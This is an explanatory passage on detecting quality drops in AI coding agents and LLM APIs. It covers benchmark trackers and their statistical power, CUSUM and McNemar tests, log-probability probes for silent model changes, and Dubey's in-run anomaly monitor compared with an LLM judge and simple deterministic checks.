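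A popular coding agent gets through 1,160 tasks very quickly, so there was probably enough data, but users' sessions aren't labeled as successes or failures. Anthropic says it could diagnose the problem because people sent feedback or posted examples that it could reproduce. But complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, because satisfied users seldom report successes and the number of complaints depends on who bothers to write.

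Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to the prompt, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. It will release changes that might reduce quality gradually. A gradual release provides the comparison group that the English hospital study lacked, because people on the old and new versions send similar tasks in the same week.

### A daily benchmark from outside

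In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. Anthropic's account of the faults prompted an outside company, MarginLab, to set up a public tracker of Claude Code's performance, according to *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* (qwesr123). The tracker runs the latest release of Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark that grades code with tests.

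In January 2026, the tracker flagged a fall in the pass rate from 58% to 54%. A member of the Claude Code team replied that the harness had developed a fault on 26 January and that the company had rolled it back on 28 January. Given the arithmetic, it is doubtful that this confirmed the tracker worked, although many readers thought it did.

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 58%, the standard deviation of one day's result is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7 percentage points. An ordinary test at the 5% level therefore flags only swings of about 14 points or more, and it catches a true fall of 14 points only half the time. A fall of four points becomes significant after about 585 tasks, or 12 days. A two-day fault would have had to cut the pass rate by 24 points on each day to lower a 12-day average by four points, and it may explain part of the fall or none of it.

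A CUSUM has the same problem. If it is designed to detect a four-point fall in the pass rate, with one false alarm per 10,000 tasks (200 days), it takes about 800 tasks, or 16 days, to raise the alarm. A fault would have to lower the pass rate by about 16 points to be detected within two days on average.

More runs would help detect a shift. A co-creator of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab said its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 if it paid by use. At that rate, the larger design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

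An easier improvement is to account for the tasks staying the same. The 14-point margin is calculated as if every task were equally uncertain, but some are so easy or so hard that their results almost never change. Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks always pass, 12 always fail and the other 18 each pass about half the time. The average is still 58%, but the daily margin shrinks to about 8 points.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* uses McNemar's test to decide whether a cheaper version of a model is really worse. The test compares the two versions task by task and counts only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, 30 pass with the old version and fail with the new one, and 10 do the reverse, so the pass rate falls by four points. Chance produces a gap that large between two totals about one time in five, so comparing the totals would not show that the new version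 is worse. McNemar's test would, because chance produces a split as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 600 comparisons.

A tracker like this would not have reliably caught all three changes in March and April. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, or 1,700 tasks, which is enough to detect a fall of about four points if the tracker used the default setting. The prompt instruction lasted four days, which is too short to detect a drop of 3%. The tracker would have missed the deletion bug however long it lasted, unless the benchmark left its sessions idle for an hour.

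### Detecting a changed model

A much cheaper check tests only whether the model behind an API has changed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values vary a little between identical requests, but their averages stay the same as long as the model and the system that runs it don't change.

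In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model). They asked for a single token in reply. To find changes, they compared the average log probabilities in neighbouring windows of 24 replies. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They mention CUSUM as a possible next step.

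The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. An hourly check costs 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices. In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single additional training step.

None of the 37 has a confirmed cause. Two of the providers the researchers contacted did not answer, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. More importantly, a changed model does not necessarily make more errors. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text.

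The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detects model changes without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. The provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. An agent built on that endpoint may well have made fewer errors afterwards.

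A supervisor can treat such an alert like a notice of an update. It raises the starting odds that the agent has degraded and is a good reason to label more tasks for a while. The two studies also give rough rates of unannounced model changes. For an agent that completes 50 tasks a day, the rates work out to one change per 21,000 tasks in one study and one per 7,600 in the other, though the studies used different endpoints and criteria. Those estimates don't include changes to prompts and tools, which this method can detect only if they reach the endpoint it probes. Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout the Claude Code episode, so probing it would not have revealed the problem.

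### Alarms inside a single run

The monitors described so far use one outcome per task. Dubey instead runs a CUSUM on the steps within a task, to catch a failure before the agent finishes. This method needs only healthy runs to train on, not labelled failures.

1. After each step, record a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and facts such as the tool it used, the time it took and any error.
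2. Let a small network that has learned from healthy runs predict the next step's record. The size of its error is the "surprise".
3. Add any surprise beyond the normal level to a sum that can't fall below zero, with a separate sum for each of the three kinds of data.
4. Raise the alarm when the largest sum passes a limit that few healthy runs reach, for example 5% of them.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs of agents built on three small open models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and caused most of the failures deliberately. The monitor caught more of some kinds of failure than others.

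| Failure | Share detected, by data set |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| The agent abruptly leaves its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five data sets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects odd behaviour much better than bad information, because an agent that works steadily from the wrong document behaves normally. It also missed slow drift away from the goal, because each step was close to the one before. The CUSUM needs time to show its advantage over a simpler method that looks at each step alone. That advantage was 40 percentage points when a run continued for at least nine steps after things went wrong, but only nine points when it ended within three.

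The language-model judge from the same study had an overall sensitivity of 54.8%, and its strengths were nearly the opposite of the monitor's. It caught all 21 cases of an abandoned goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information, all of which the monitor caught. A supervisor who can run both would catch more failures than the overall sensitivity of either one suggests.

Failures that arose on their own were harder to detect. In 30 runs at a setting that makes the model's choices more random, the agents failed 11 times. In seven of those failures they stopped without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty or unfinished reply caught all seven. The monitor caught one of three invented figures. Even after Dubey recalibrated it for the more random setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

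The monitor did worst when it was moved to another model. Dubey calibrated it on agents that used Qwen 2.5 and applied it to agents that used Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. It raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs and was barely better than chance at ranking failing runs above healthy ones. After Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama agents, it worked well again, so the problem was the old calibration rather than the new agents.

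A new model is one of the main reasons to watch an agent closely. Yet if the provider replaces the model, the monitor will stop three in four healthy runs until someone refits it on healthy runs from the new model. Refitting takes less than two seconds, but a person or a reliable test must first establish which runs were healthy.

Dubey had more success with two simple checks that need no calibration. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs, which Dubey had not used to write the checks, they caught 93% of failures with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs.

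The gap greatly affects how many tasks a supervisor needs to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose the supervisor uses the monitor's alarms as labels for an agent that fails 2% of its tasks when healthy and 10% when degraded. Only about 6% of the alarms on the healthy agent would be on real failures, and the supervisor would need about 30 times as many tasks to detect the change as with correct labels. With the two checks, the supervisor would need about 1.1 times as many, or 2.6 times as many if the checks' true false-alarm rate is 4.6%, the highest rate plausible given 64 clean runs.

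These checks suit tasks with a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. Dubey's agents also failed nearly half of their tasks, so a better agent may fail in ways the checks don't cover. Where the checks apply, they can also help repair a run. When a run failed a check, Dubey returned it to its last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check it had failed, but not the right answer. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for a simple retry, and raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73%.
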